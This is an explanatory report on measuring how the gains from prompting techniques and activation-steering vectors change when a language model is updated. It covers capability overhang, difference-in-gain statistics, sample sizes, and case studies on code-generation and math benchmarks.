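# How model updates change the effect of prompting and steering interventions

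## What are prompting and steering interventions, and what does a model update change?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. Its output depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Prompting and steering interventions are additions to that text or to the network's internal activity while the model runs, meant to improve its performance or behavior without changing its weights. An intervention's gain is the score with it minus the score without it, called the baseline, on the same version of the model and the same tasks.

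Leading laboratories release new models every few weeks or months, according to *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of how academic papers test language models. Someone who has spent a month perfecting a prompt for one version therefore soon has to decide what to do with it on the next. The prompt may help less or more than it did before, or it may now do harm. Explaining such a change requires knowing what each kind of intervention acts on and which parts of the model an update replaces.

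### Interventions in the prompt

A model generates text one token at a time. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, write the process as a product. If x is the prompt and y₁, …, y_L are the tokens of the response, then

P(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

where π is the model's estimate of the probability of the next token given everything before it. The prompt appears in every factor, so a sentence added to x can shift the whole response. Prompting techniques all use this one channel and differ in what they put into it.

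The simplest prompting intervention is an instruction, such as "Answer in one sentence, and say so if the document does not contain the answer." Standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation form a system prompt. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, defines a system prompt as the instructions, guidelines and context that a model receives before a user interaction begins. A bank might open every session with "You help customers with their accounts. Do not give investment advice."

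Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples in the prompt. To sort product reviews, one can write "Great battery: positive. Broke in a week: negative. Late, but works well:" and let the model continue. The two solved examples show the task and the form of the answer without any instruction. Many-shot prompting uses hundreds or thousands of examples, such as eight hundred translated sentences before the one to be translated. It became practical only when models could accept very long inputs.

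Chain-of-thought prompting means asking the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. If the question is what twelve pens cost at three for £2, adding "Work through this step by step" tends to produce something like "twelve pens make four groups of three, and four groups cost £8." The product above suggests why this can help. Each generated token appears to the right of the bar in all later factors, so "four groups" is part of the model's input when it computes the final figure. Developers have since trained many models to write such reasoning without being asked, so asking these models for it may add little.

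### Activation steering

Steering changes how the network computes π without changing the prompt. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) writes the state of the residual stream at a given layer and position as a vector h of length d, where d is the model's hidden size. In Llama 2 7B, an openly downloadable model from Meta, d is 4,096. The state after the last layer determines the next-token probabilities, so changing h at an earlier layer can change those probabilities through the layers that follow.

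One can picture h as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Moving in certain directions in that space corresponds to more or less of some recognisable property, and steering relies on this correspondence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the properties for which researchers have found such directions. A steering vector is an estimate of one such direction.

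The usual way to build it is Contrastive Activation Addition, or CAA, and it begins with pairs of contrasting prompts. In the version that Im and Li describe, both prompts of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, and each ends with an answer letter already filled in. The positive prompt ends with the letter for the wanted behaviour, the negative prompt with the letter for its opposite. The researcher runs both through the model, records the residual stream at one chosen layer at the position of the final letter, and subtracts the negative state from the positive. Averaging over N pairs gives the vector:

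v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Averaging the differences from several pairs reduces the effect of accidents of wording. Suppose one pair gives the difference (2, 0, 1) and another gives (2, 1, −1). Their mean is (2, 0.5, 0). The first coordinate, on which the pairs agree, stays at 2, while the third, which reflected some accident of wording, cancels. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), an older method called Activation Addition uses only one pair, so it cannot average out such accidents.

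Averaging cannot remove a difference that every pair shares. If the positive prompts are always longer, or always end in "A", the vector will encode length or the letter A along with the behaviour. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) treats this as a central problem of the method, since contrasting prompts often differ in syntax, answer format or task framing as well as in the target concept. For this reason, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) randomised which letter stood for the wanted answer.

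Other methods use the direction along which the differences vary most, or the weights of a classifier that separates positive from negative states. Im and Li prove that the mean difference is the single vector v that brings the shifted negative states h⁻ + v closest, in average squared distance, to their positive partners h⁺. The theorem concerns distances between activations in the chosen pairs, so it does not guarantee that the text will change as intended, particularly on prompts unlike those in the pairs.

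Applying the vector takes one addition. While the model generates text, a small piece of code intercepts the residual stream at the chosen layer and replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

before the next layer reads it. In CAA the code does this at every token position during generation. With the toy vector above, a state of (1, 1, 1) and a strength α of 2, the new state is (5, 2, 1).

The strength α sets how far the state moves. At zero the state doesn't change, and a negative value pushes away from the behaviour that a positive value promotes. If α is too small, the output hardly changes. If it is too large, h′ is unlike the states that the later layers processed in training, and the text tends to become repetitive or incoherent. No value suits every vector, because the size of the push depends on the length of v as well as on α. Both α and the layer have to be tuned. For α, Im and Li try multipliers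 from 0.5 to 3 on a validation set and keep the best one for each method.

Some studies instead steer with a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and many features respond to a recognisable concept. Researchers can add a feature to the residual stream like any other steering vector.

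Steering takes little compute and can be freely combined with prompting. It requires access to the model's activations, which in practice means using a model with open weights or working for the developer. Someone who can reach a model only through a text interface can change only x.

### Three kinds of update

Developers build a model in two stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the network to predict a very large body of text. Post-training then makes it a usable assistant through examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass automatic checks. A new version can differ from the old one in either stage or in size.

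In the mildest kind of update, the developer post-trains the same pretrained model further, as with OpenAI's March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4. The number of layers, the hidden size and most of what the model learned in pretraining stay the same, but its behavior can change a good deal, including how literally it follows instructions and what it refuses.

A newly pretrained successor starts from random weights and usually trains on different data. Meta's Llama 3 8B is such a successor to Llama 2 7B.

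Moving to a larger model in the same family is not strictly an update, since the sizes are often released together. Llama 2 13B came out on the same day as the 7B model, with a similar training recipe but 40 layers instead of 32 and a hidden size of 5,120. People who switch to it still face the question of whether their old interventions have the same effect, and researchers use such families to vary size while holding much else constant.

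Users can't always tell from a release name which of these has happened, and other things may change along with the weights. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* counts variants with different tools or safety mitigations as versions of one model. Gringras and Salahshoor say that reasoning modes and sampling settings also affect scores, and that papers often leave them out. If a provider turns on a reasoning mode by default when it ships new weights, a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of both changes.

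You can reuse a prompt after any of the three kinds of update because every version accepts text, although a many-shot prompt may be too long if the new model takes shorter inputs. Even if the prompt still runs, it may not have the same effect.

A steering vector is a list of numbers whose meaning depends on one model's internal coordinates. A larger model can have a larger hidden state, and a vector of 4,096 numbers cannot be added to a state of 5,120. The problem is easier to miss when a new pretraining run keeps the same hidden size. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B both have a hidden size of 4,096, so adding a vector from one to the other causes no error, but nothing in training makes coordinate 17 represent the same thing in both models.

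The coordinates of a model's residual stream are arbitrary. Suppose we rotate the stream, so that every state h becomes Rh for some rotation R. We also replace each weight matrix W that reads from the stream with WRᵀ, and rotate whatever the layers write to the stream in the same way. Because RᵀR is the identity, WRᵀ(Rh) = Wh, and the rotated model gives the same output as the original for every prompt. (Normalisation between layers complicates the algebra but doesn't change the conclusion.) If we then add the original model's steering vector v, scaled by α, to both streams, the next computation receives Wh + αWv in the original model and Wh + αWRᵀv in the rotated one, which generally differ. The vector therefore works as intended only on the original model, even though any prompt works equally well on both.

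Steering vectors are most likely to carry over when the update is further post-training, because the new weights start from the old ones and the coordinates should not be scrambled. How much of the old direction's effect remains can only be determined by experiment.

A researcher can still reuse the method for computing the vector. The contrasting prompts are text, so the researcher can run them through the new version, compute a new v, and choose the layer and α again. We call an intervention frozen if it is carried over unchanged and re-tuned if it is rebuilt for the new version. If a frozen vector fails, we can infer little about whether a re-tuned one would succeed.

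### Capability that ordinary use does not show

All of these techniques can also be used to find out what a model can do. Elicitation is the search for prompts, tools, training or steering that bring out a model's best performance. It matters because models often turn out to have abilities that nobody noticed at release. Simon Willison's *4 items tagged “jackclark”* quotes a March 2023 remark by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that GPT-4, like GPT-3 before it, "has a capability overhang". Clark meant that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do. In this sense, a capability overhang is capability that a model has but does not show in ordinary use. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 438*, applied the phrase again to hacking skills that appeared when researchers placed language models inside purpose-built software. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026)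 uses the term in a different, economic sense, for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people and businesses get from them.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation measured and what stronger elicitation would have shown. It describes a particular test, while an overhang describes a model and how people commonly use it, so a model can have a large overhang even when a very thorough evaluation of it has almost no gap.

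Safety evaluators worry about the gap because their results inform decisions about release. For example, a model tested with one plain prompt might find exploitable flaws in software in 10 problems out of 100, and the developer might judge the risk acceptable. After release, thousands of users try other prompts and attach tools, and some get the same model to solve 40. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a provider's capability evaluation is a lower bound on what the model can do. The EU's code of practice addresses this concern. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and to match the abilities of likely misusers.

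Model updates make elicitation harder. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes current elicitation methods as transferring poorly across models and tasks. An evaluator who reuses last year's best prompts on this year's model may be running a weak test without knowing it.

Suppose a prompt raised the old version's score on a test from 60% to 75% but makes no difference on the new version. The gain may have been absorbed, meaning that the new version reaches the old prompted score without the prompt, so the user can delete it. Or the intervention may be broken, meaning that it no longer works but a different prompt or a re-tuned vector could still elicit the capability. If the prompt now lowers the score, its effect has reversed. Checking the new version's baseline helps distinguish these cases, but it is not always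 enough. Even if the new version scores 75% with and without the old prompt, which suggests absorption, a prompt written for that version might raise the score to 90%. An evaluator who tested only the old prompt would miss that further gain.

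## How is a change in gain measured across versions?

Comparing an intervention across two versions takes four scores. If S(v, with) and S(v, without) are the scores of version v with the intervention and without it, the gain is

G(v) = S(v, with) − S(v, without)

and the change from version 1 to version 2 is

G(2) − G(1) = [S(2, with) − S(1, with)] − [S(2, without) − S(1, without)]

The second line regroups the four scores. The first bracket is the change in the treated score (the score with the intervention), and the second is the change in the baseline. The gain therefore shrinks whenever the baseline rises more than the treated score, even if both rise.

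In an invented example, a prompt raises version 1's score on a test from 60% to 75% and version 2's from 85% to 90%. Between versions, the baseline rises by 25 points and the treated score by 15, so the gain falls by 10 points, from 15 to 5.

Statisticians call this quantity an interaction. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the same expression for trials of two treatments at once: p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, where p₁₁ is the response rate of patients who receive both treatments, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the rates of those who receive only one, and p₀₀ is the rate of those who receive neither. Here the two treatments are the prompt and the update. Economists call the same subtraction difference-in-differences, but they usually cannot observe what would have happened to a treated region without its policy. They assume it would have followed the same trend as the untreated regions,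 and *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) gives several reasons to doubt this in practice. Someone testing language models doesn't need the assumption while both versions are available, since they can run each version with and without the prompt.

### Which score moved

Suppose again that version 1 scores 60% without the prompt and 75% with it. The invented results below each show a different outcome for version 2.

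| Outcome | Version 2 without | Version 2 with | Gain | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed | 75% | 75% | 0 | baseline up 15 |
| Broken | 60% | 60% | 0 | treated score down 15 |
| Reversed | 75% | 68% | −7 | baseline up 15, treated score down 7 |
| Strengthened | 62% | 85% | +23 | treated score up 10, baseline up 2 |

In practice, both scores often change. If version 2 scores 68% with and without the intervention, the rise in the baseline accounts for 8 of the 15 points of lost gain, and the fall in the treated score accounts for the other 7.

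The subtraction doesn't show why the gain changed. Version 2 could also score 75% with and without the prompt if it had improved for unrelated reasons and the prompt had stopped having any effect on it. Results for single tasks can help distinguish this from absorption. One can list the tasks that version 1 solved only with the prompt and check how version 2 does on them without it. If version 2 solves nearly all of them, absorption is the likelier explanation. If it fails many of them and makes up the difference on other tasks, the prompt may have stopped working while the baseline rose for unrelated reasons.

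An average gain over several tests can hide losses on some of them. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tests soft prompts, which are learned vectors that take the place of words in the prompt. The prompts were trained for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, and moved unchanged to the newer Qwen3.5-9B. Over 20 datasets, they raised mean average precision, the usual score for object detection, by an average of 0.8 points. But they raised it on only 13 of the datasets, by an average of 2.9 points, and lowered it on the other 7 by an average of 3.1.

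The measured gain also depends on which prompt serves as the baseline. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with several prompts, including the standard prompt from HELM, a public benchmarking framework. On HeadQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91.2% with HELM's standard prompt and 88.7% with the same instruction in a different format. With chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, it scored 92.2%. The gain from chain-of-thought prompting is therefore 1.0 or 3.5 points, depending on the baseline. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so some of the difference may be noise. Still, someone who changed the baseline format between model versions without noting it could easily mistake the result for a change in gain. AISI's checklist for elicitation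 experiments includes choosing an appropriate baseline.

### The choice of scale

How large a decline looks depends on the scale. The table shows the first invented example on four of them.

| Measure of the gain | Version 1 (60% → 75%) | Version 2 (85% → 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 15 | 5 |
| Ratio of scores | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| Share of errors removed | 37.5% | 33% |
| Odds ratio | 2.0 | 1.6 |

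The prompt cuts errors per hundred tasks from 40 to 25 on version 1 and from 15 to 10 on version 2. The gain shrinks by two thirds in percentage points, from 15 to 5, but the share of errors removed falls only slightly, from 37.5% to about 33%. The odds of success, which are the success rate divided by the failure rate, rise from 1.5 to 3 on version 1 (a factor of 2) and from about 5.7 to 9 on version 2 (a factor of about 1.6).

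One way to measure a change in gain is to compare version 2's prompted score with the score it would have had if the prompt had worked as well as before. That predicted score is 90.6% if the prompt removes the same share of errors, 91.9% if the odds ratio stays the same, and 100% if the prompt adds the same number of points. The measured score of 90% is close to the first two predictions.

That last prediction shows the effect of a ceiling. The gain can't exceed 100% minus the baseline, so with a baseline of 85% even a perfect prompt can add only 15 points. The usable ceiling may be lower still. Suppose 8% of the answers in the test's key are wrong, so that a model which always answers correctly scores 92%. The prompt then gains 15 of the 32 available points on version 1 and 5 of the 7 on version 2, so as a share of the available points its effect has grown. Aali and colleagues suspect that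 scores near the ceiling explain the small gains on HeadQA. They also found small gains on Medec, a test of finding errors in clinical notes, but the standard prompt scored only 52% to 69% there, and they suspect the models lacked the necessary knowledge.

According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives an example in which a treatment raises one group's outcome from 5 to 10 and another's from 15 to 20. The difference is 5 in both groups, but the ratio is 2 in the first and 1.33 in the second. So if an update and a prompt both improve scores, the gain from the prompt will differ between versions on at least one of these scales.

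Even whether a gain grew or shrank between versions can depend on the scale. If a prompt takes version 1 from 10% to 20% and version 2 from 40% to 55%, the gain grows from 10 points to 15, but the odds ratio falls from 2.25 to 1.83. *Annual Research Review*, which discusses this problem for studies of developmental disorders, notes, however, that a factor that raises the outcome in one group and lowers it in the other does so on every scale. A finding that an update reversed a prompt's effect is therefore more robust than a finding that it reduced the effect.

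The same article favors absolute differences for public health and multiplicative measures for studying mechanisms that work in stages. A similar division makes sense for prompts. The absolute difference is more useful to someone who pays for every failed task, because it shows that the prompt now prevents 5 failures per hundred instead of 15. The share of errors removed or the odds ratio is more useful for judging whether the prompt still does the same thing to the model. Readers can compute any of these measures if a study publishes all four scores.

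### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposed measuring gains in units of training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the intervention, and a model of the same family would need an estimated compute C′ to reach that score without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A value of 5 means that the intervention helps on that test as much as training with five times the compute. The definition depends only on when two scores are equal, so any rescaling that preserves the order of scores leaves the result unchanged.

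Davidson and colleagues estimated C′ from published results instead of training new models. They mainly looked for cases where a smaller model with the intervention beat a larger one without it. On the SuperGLUE language-understanding tests, GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and solved examples in the prompt outscored the 175-billion-weight version without examples. Both versions had trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and the gain was more than 175/6.7, or about 26. The same calculation gave only about 2 on two other tests.

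If scores are available for several model sizes, one can fit a curve of score against compute and read C′ from it. If the score rises by k points for every tenfold increase in compute, a gain of G points has a compute-equivalent of 10^(G/k). In the invented example with k = 20, the 15-point gain on version 1 is equivalent to using 5.6 times the compute, and the 5-point gain on version 2 to using 1.8 times. But curves usually flatten near a ceiling. If k is only 8 for scores above 85%, the 5-point gain is equivalent to using 4.2 times the compute, and much of the apparent decline disappears.

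Estimates of compute-equivalent gain can vary widely between models and datasets. For chain-of-thought prompting, Davidson and colleagues first estimated a gain of about 9 on a test of school mathematics, using Google's PaLM models. They then repeated the calculation with another family of models and eight other datasets. Seven gave values between 1.2 and 2. The eighth gave 0.05, which they dismissed as meaningless because the larger model had done worse than the smaller one. They attribute the lower values partly to less mathematical tasks and partly to PaLM, whose largest model was trained on too little text for its size. Extra compute therefore improved PaLM's results less than it should have, which made the prompt look more valuable by comparison. If more compute doesn't help at all, the compute-equivalent gain has no meaning.

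Compute-equivalent gain can also vary with model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which applies the idea to training methods, therefore replaces the single number with a function of compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise separates training advances that already help at small scale from those that bring large benefits only with more compute. A change in compute-equivalent gain after an update may thus come from the new model's scale, its training recipe or the intervention. Telling these apart requires models of several sizes for each version, which users of a commercial model rarely have.

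### Frozen and re-tuned interventions

All the gains so far were measured with one fixed prompt. Studies of updates often confuse whether that frozen prompt still helps with whether a prompt written for the new version would. Suppose someone rewrites the prompt for version 2 and reaches 93%. The frozen prompt adds 5 points on version 2, and the re-tuned one adds 8. Re-tuning therefore recovers 3 of the 10 points by which the gain fell, and the other 7 remain lost.

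Users deciding whether to keep an old prompt need the frozen gain, while evaluators who want to know what a model can do need the re-tuned gain. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) ran the same prompt templates on older and newer models, which measures frozen gains. They conclude that developers should adapt their prompting to each model generation, but a frozen comparison doesn't measure how much of the gain adapting would recover.

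Experiments that move optimised prompts between models suggest that the distinction matters. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) optimised prompts for DeepSeek-V3 and tested them on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The prompts usually still helped, though generally by less than on DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they did worse than the unoptimised originals. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts taken from another model lowered accuracy on a test of logical inference by 1.4% on average.

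Re-tuning doesn't always give the best result, though. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) describes 49 transfers of puzzle-solving prompts from one model to another, of which 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and 2 left it unchanged. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more accurate with a prompt optimised for Jev 1.13 than with any of the prompts optimised for DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, so the optimisers had evidently missed better prompts. A re-tuned gain is the best that one search found, so it depends on the effort put into that search. If a team spent months on the prompt for version 1 and an afternoon on the one for version 2, a smaller gain on version 2 may reflect only the difference in effort.

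### Why the best gain found is a lower bound

Let O(v) be the capability overhang of version v on a test: the highest score that any intervention could draw from it, minus the baseline. (Prompts that contain the answers don't count, since they supply the capability instead of eliciting it.) An evaluator tries some of the possible interventions. The best of a few cannot be better than the best of all, so

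best gain found ≤ O(v) ≤ 100% − S(v, without)

A best gain of zero therefore means that nothing the evaluator tried has helped. It doesn't prove that the overhang is zero.

For the same reason, subtracting one version's best gain from the other's doesn't give the change in overhang. Suppose the best prompts found raise version 1 from 30% to 45% and version 2 from 40% to 45%. The gain has fallen from 15 points to 5, but the overhang is between 15 and 70 points for version 1 and between 5 and 60 for version 2, so it may well have grown. The upper limit is only informative when the baseline is near 100%. If the baselines are 60% and 85% and the best prompt found raises version 1 by 15 points, the overhang on that test cannot have grown, because version 2 has at most 15 points left to gain, though a harder test of the same skill might leave far more room.

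More searching raises the lower bound, but there is no natural stopping point. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that in evaluations of dangerous capabilities, there will always be another way to improve the score. It sets the target at the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but doesn't specify how much elicitation that takes. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* asks providers to publish the elicitation conditions along with the score, so that others know what the evaluators tried.

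### How many tasks a comparison needs

Small gains need large tests. The efficient design runs the same tasks with and without the prompt and looks at the tasks whose outcome changes. Let d be the share of tasks that change in either direction and δ the gain. The number of tasks needed is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size δ. If 5% of tasks change from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong, d is 7%, δ is 3 points, and n is about 603. Leaving out the small δ² term gives 610, which is slightly more cautious.

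Testing the two conditions on different tasks would take over 4,000 tasks for each, if the baseline is 60%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, warns that using a standard calculator for unpaired data and then adjusting the result for pairing can give half the correct sample size, 515 instead of 1,028 in one example. The required number also depends heavily on d. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gets 969 questions for a 3-point difference between two models because he assumes larger differences on individual questions.

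A change in gain is harder to detect than a single gain because it includes the noise of both gains. If the tasks the prompt affects in one version are unrelated to those it affects in the other, the variance doubles, and detecting a 3-point change in gain takes about 1,220 tasks. Each task needs four answers instead of two, so the evaluator has to collect about 4,900 answers, compared with 1,220 for a single gain. If the prompt tends to affect the same tasks in both versions, some of the noise cancels and fewer tasks are needed.

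Many tests are smaller than this. Rudyk and colleagues used 218 programming tasks. If 7% of outcomes change and each task gets one answer, a test of that size can reliably detect only changes in gain of about 7 points or more. Rudyk and colleagues drew three answers per prompt, which reduces the noise somewhat. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) argues more generally that small test sets can reliably reveal only large improvements.

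A change in gain needs its own significance test. A common mistake is to test the gain on each version separately and compare the results. Suppose a prompt raises the score on 400 tasks by 4 points on version 1 and 2 points on version 2, with a standard error of 1.3 for each gain. Only the first gain is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the prompt has stopped working. The change is 2 points with a standard error of 1.9, so it could easily be due to chance.

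Models also give different answers to the same question on different runs, so Miller recommends averaging several answers per question. In one of his examples, which has 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Questions that share a passage or are translations of one another provide less information than the same number of independent questions. Miller found that accounting for this overlap tripled the standard error in one reading test.

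Searching for the best prompt also biases the measured gain upward. If an evaluator tries 20 useless prompts on 600 tasks, and each changes 7% of the outcomes at random, the best-scoring prompt will show a gain of about 2 points by luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this effect for leaderboards and lowers the joint leaders' scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, by 0.9 points to 78.3%. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and scoring it on another. Aali and colleagues did this, using as few as 35 questions to choose the prompt for one benchmark. Choosing on so few questions may well yield a mediocre prompt, but it cannot inflate the final score, so the measured gain can still serve as a lower bound on the overhang, within its margin of error.

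## Do gains from prompting techniques last from one version to the next?

Some gains last, depending largely on what the technique adds to the prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning has lost much of its value on models trained to reason without being asked. Solved examples help some new versions less than they helped the previous ones, but help others at least as much. Gains have lasted best where the technique gives the model extra attempts at a question or supplies facts it could not have worked out, such as the result of running its code. Most of the evidence comes from small tests on models from 2024 or earlier, and few studies tested both the old and new versions with and without the technique, which is necessary to compare gains.

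### Five techniques on three pairs of models

In the most direct test, Rudyk and colleagues at the University of Rostock gave five prompts to three pairs of older and newer models: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and Mistral 7B and Mistral Large. The tasks were Python functions from real GitHub projects, and many of the functions had to work with other code in the same project. A function counted as solved if it passed a set of tests. The researchers dropped 23 of the 218 tasks because at least one reply was unusable, for example because it contained no code or hit the length limit. They ran every prompt three times on each of the remaining 195 tasks.

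The baseline prompt included the task and a request for one block of Python. The few-shot prompt added two input-output pairs for the target function. The chain-of-thought prompt included an instruction to think carefully and explain the answer step by step. Contrastive chain-of-thought added two correct worked explanations and two wrong ones, made by shuffling variable names, numbers and function names within a correct explanation. An adapted version of program-of-thought included an instruction to express the reasoning steps in code.

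The paper gives each gain as a percentage of the baseline, so a gain of 8 tasks on a baseline of 82 appears as 10%. The table converts the results to tasks solved out of 195, averaged over the three runs.

| Model | Baseline | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Contrastive | Program-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
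| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |

Six of these gains on the older models, all four on Mistral 7B and two on GPT-3.5, are large enough that losing them would matter. Three of the six shrank or vanished on the newer model, and the other three grew.

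Chain-of-thought prompting on the Mistral models is a clear case of absorption. From Mistral 7B to Mistral Large, the score without the prompt rose from 67.7 to 79.3 tasks, while the score with it rose only from 74.3 to 76.3. Mistral Large therefore does better without the prompt than Mistral 7B does with it. The gain from few-shot prompting didn't shrink, although the baseline rose just as much. This is probably because the input-output examples can settle details of the wanted function that its description leaves open, which even a better model would otherwise have to guess. However, the difference between these two models doesn't represent an ordinary update well. Mistral Large has about 123 billion weights and Mistral 7B has 7 billion, so the comparison may mostly show the effect of size.

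The drop in the GPT few-shot gain, from 8.3 tasks with GPT-3.5 to 2.3 with GPT-4o, is harder to explain. Rudyk and colleagues suggest that newer GPT models have increasingly internalised what such prompts used to supply. If so, GPT-4o's score without examples should have risen towards the 90 tasks that GPT-3.5 solved with them. It rose by only one task, while the score with examples fell from 90 to 85, so it seems more likely that the examples became less effective than that the model stopped needing them.

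It may also have been neither. The Rostock study partly replicates an earlier one by Khojah and colleagues, who had given GPT-4o the same few-shot prompts. On the same 195 tasks, they found that the examples raised its score from 47.7% to 51.6%, a gain of about 7.6 tasks. The two measurements of GPT-4o's gain differ by about five tasks, while the supposed decline in the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o is only six. Using the earlier measurement in the table would remove almost all of that decline. The two studies aren't fully comparable, because GPT-4o scored several points lower in the replication with every prompt they shared, for reasons that remain unclear. But the result depends so much on which team ran the test that it is only weak evidence of a decline.

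The Qwen models showed the opposite pattern. Examples lowered Qwen2's score by four tasks and raised Qwen2.5's by about two, and the contrastive prompt went from a loss of 3.7 to a gain of 4.7. This is the best-matched pair of the three, since both models have about 7 billion weights and nearly the same baseline. We would not expect a newer model to start benefiting from prompts that harmed the older one if prompting techniques simply became less effective with age.

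Rudyk and colleagues did not test any of these changes for significance. By the earlier estimate, a test of this size can reliably detect only changes in gain of at least about 15 tasks, and the largest change in the table is just under 10. The three runs per prompt are of limited help because they repeat the same tasks. They show that a model behaves consistently on those 195 functions, but another 195 might give a different pattern.

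### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting did not improve GPT-3.5's results in the Rostock tests, so there was no gain to track in GPT-4o. Mathematics is a better test case. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared three prompts on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The first contained only the question. The second asked the model to think step by step and give its reasoning before the answer. The third, which Khan calls Sculpting, told the model that it was "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and had to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, avoid any outside common sense, and show all its arithmetic.

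| Model and number of problems | Question only | Step by step | Sculpting |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| gpt-4o, 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| gpt-5, 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| gpt-5, 1,317 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

The Sculpting prompt gained 9 points on gpt-4o but nothing on gpt-5, which solved 1,238 problems with either Sculpting or the bare question. Khan calls this a "Prompting Inversion" and describes the prompt as detrimental on gpt-5, but it did worse only than a simpler step-by-step prompt, which still gained 2.4 points. On the 100-problem sample, Sculpting seems to have stopped helping because gpt-5 could already solve most of the problems without it, reaching 97% on the bare question.

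On the full set, gpt-5 missed 79 problems with the bare question, so it still had room to improve. The step-by-step prompt cut the misses to 48, but Sculpting left them at 79, which suggests that limited room for improvement doesn't fully explain why Sculpting didn't help.

Khan's worked examples suggest why. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of her guests won't come. She invites 16 people and each bag costs $2, so she needs 12 bags and spends $24. With the step-by-step prompt, gpt-4o reduced the 16 guests to 12 and then multiplied by 0.75 again, which gave 9 bags and $18. With Sculpting, it took "per invited guest" literally and got the right answer.

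In another problem, Suzy's phone is 1 year old, Ben's is "two times older" than hers, and Brandon's is four times older than Ben's. The expected answer is 8. With the step-by-step prompt, gpt-5 read the phrases as most people would and got 8. With Sculpting, it took "two times older" to mean the age of Suzy's phone plus twice that age, which makes Ben's phone 3 and Brandon's 15. (Khan lists the model's answer as 12, but the printed reasoning leads to 15.) Sculpting's ban on common sense, which stopped gpt-4o from adding a false assumption, also stopped gpt-5 from understanding an idiom. These examples are weak evidence, because gpt-5 made only three errors on the 100 problems with Sculpting, the same number as with the bare question. The next section returns to models that follow instructions too literally.

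On gpt-4o, Sculpting solved four more problems out of 100 than the step-by-step prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if Sculpting corrected four of the step-by-step prompt's errors and introduced none, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight (p = 0.125). Khan's classification of the errors suggests that it corrected about six and introduced two, which gives p of about 0.29. The 9-point gain over the bare question is stronger evidence of a real effect. Sculpting failed on only three problems in total, so at most three of the problems gpt-4o solved with the bare question can have gone wrong under Sculpting, and p is at most about 0.035.

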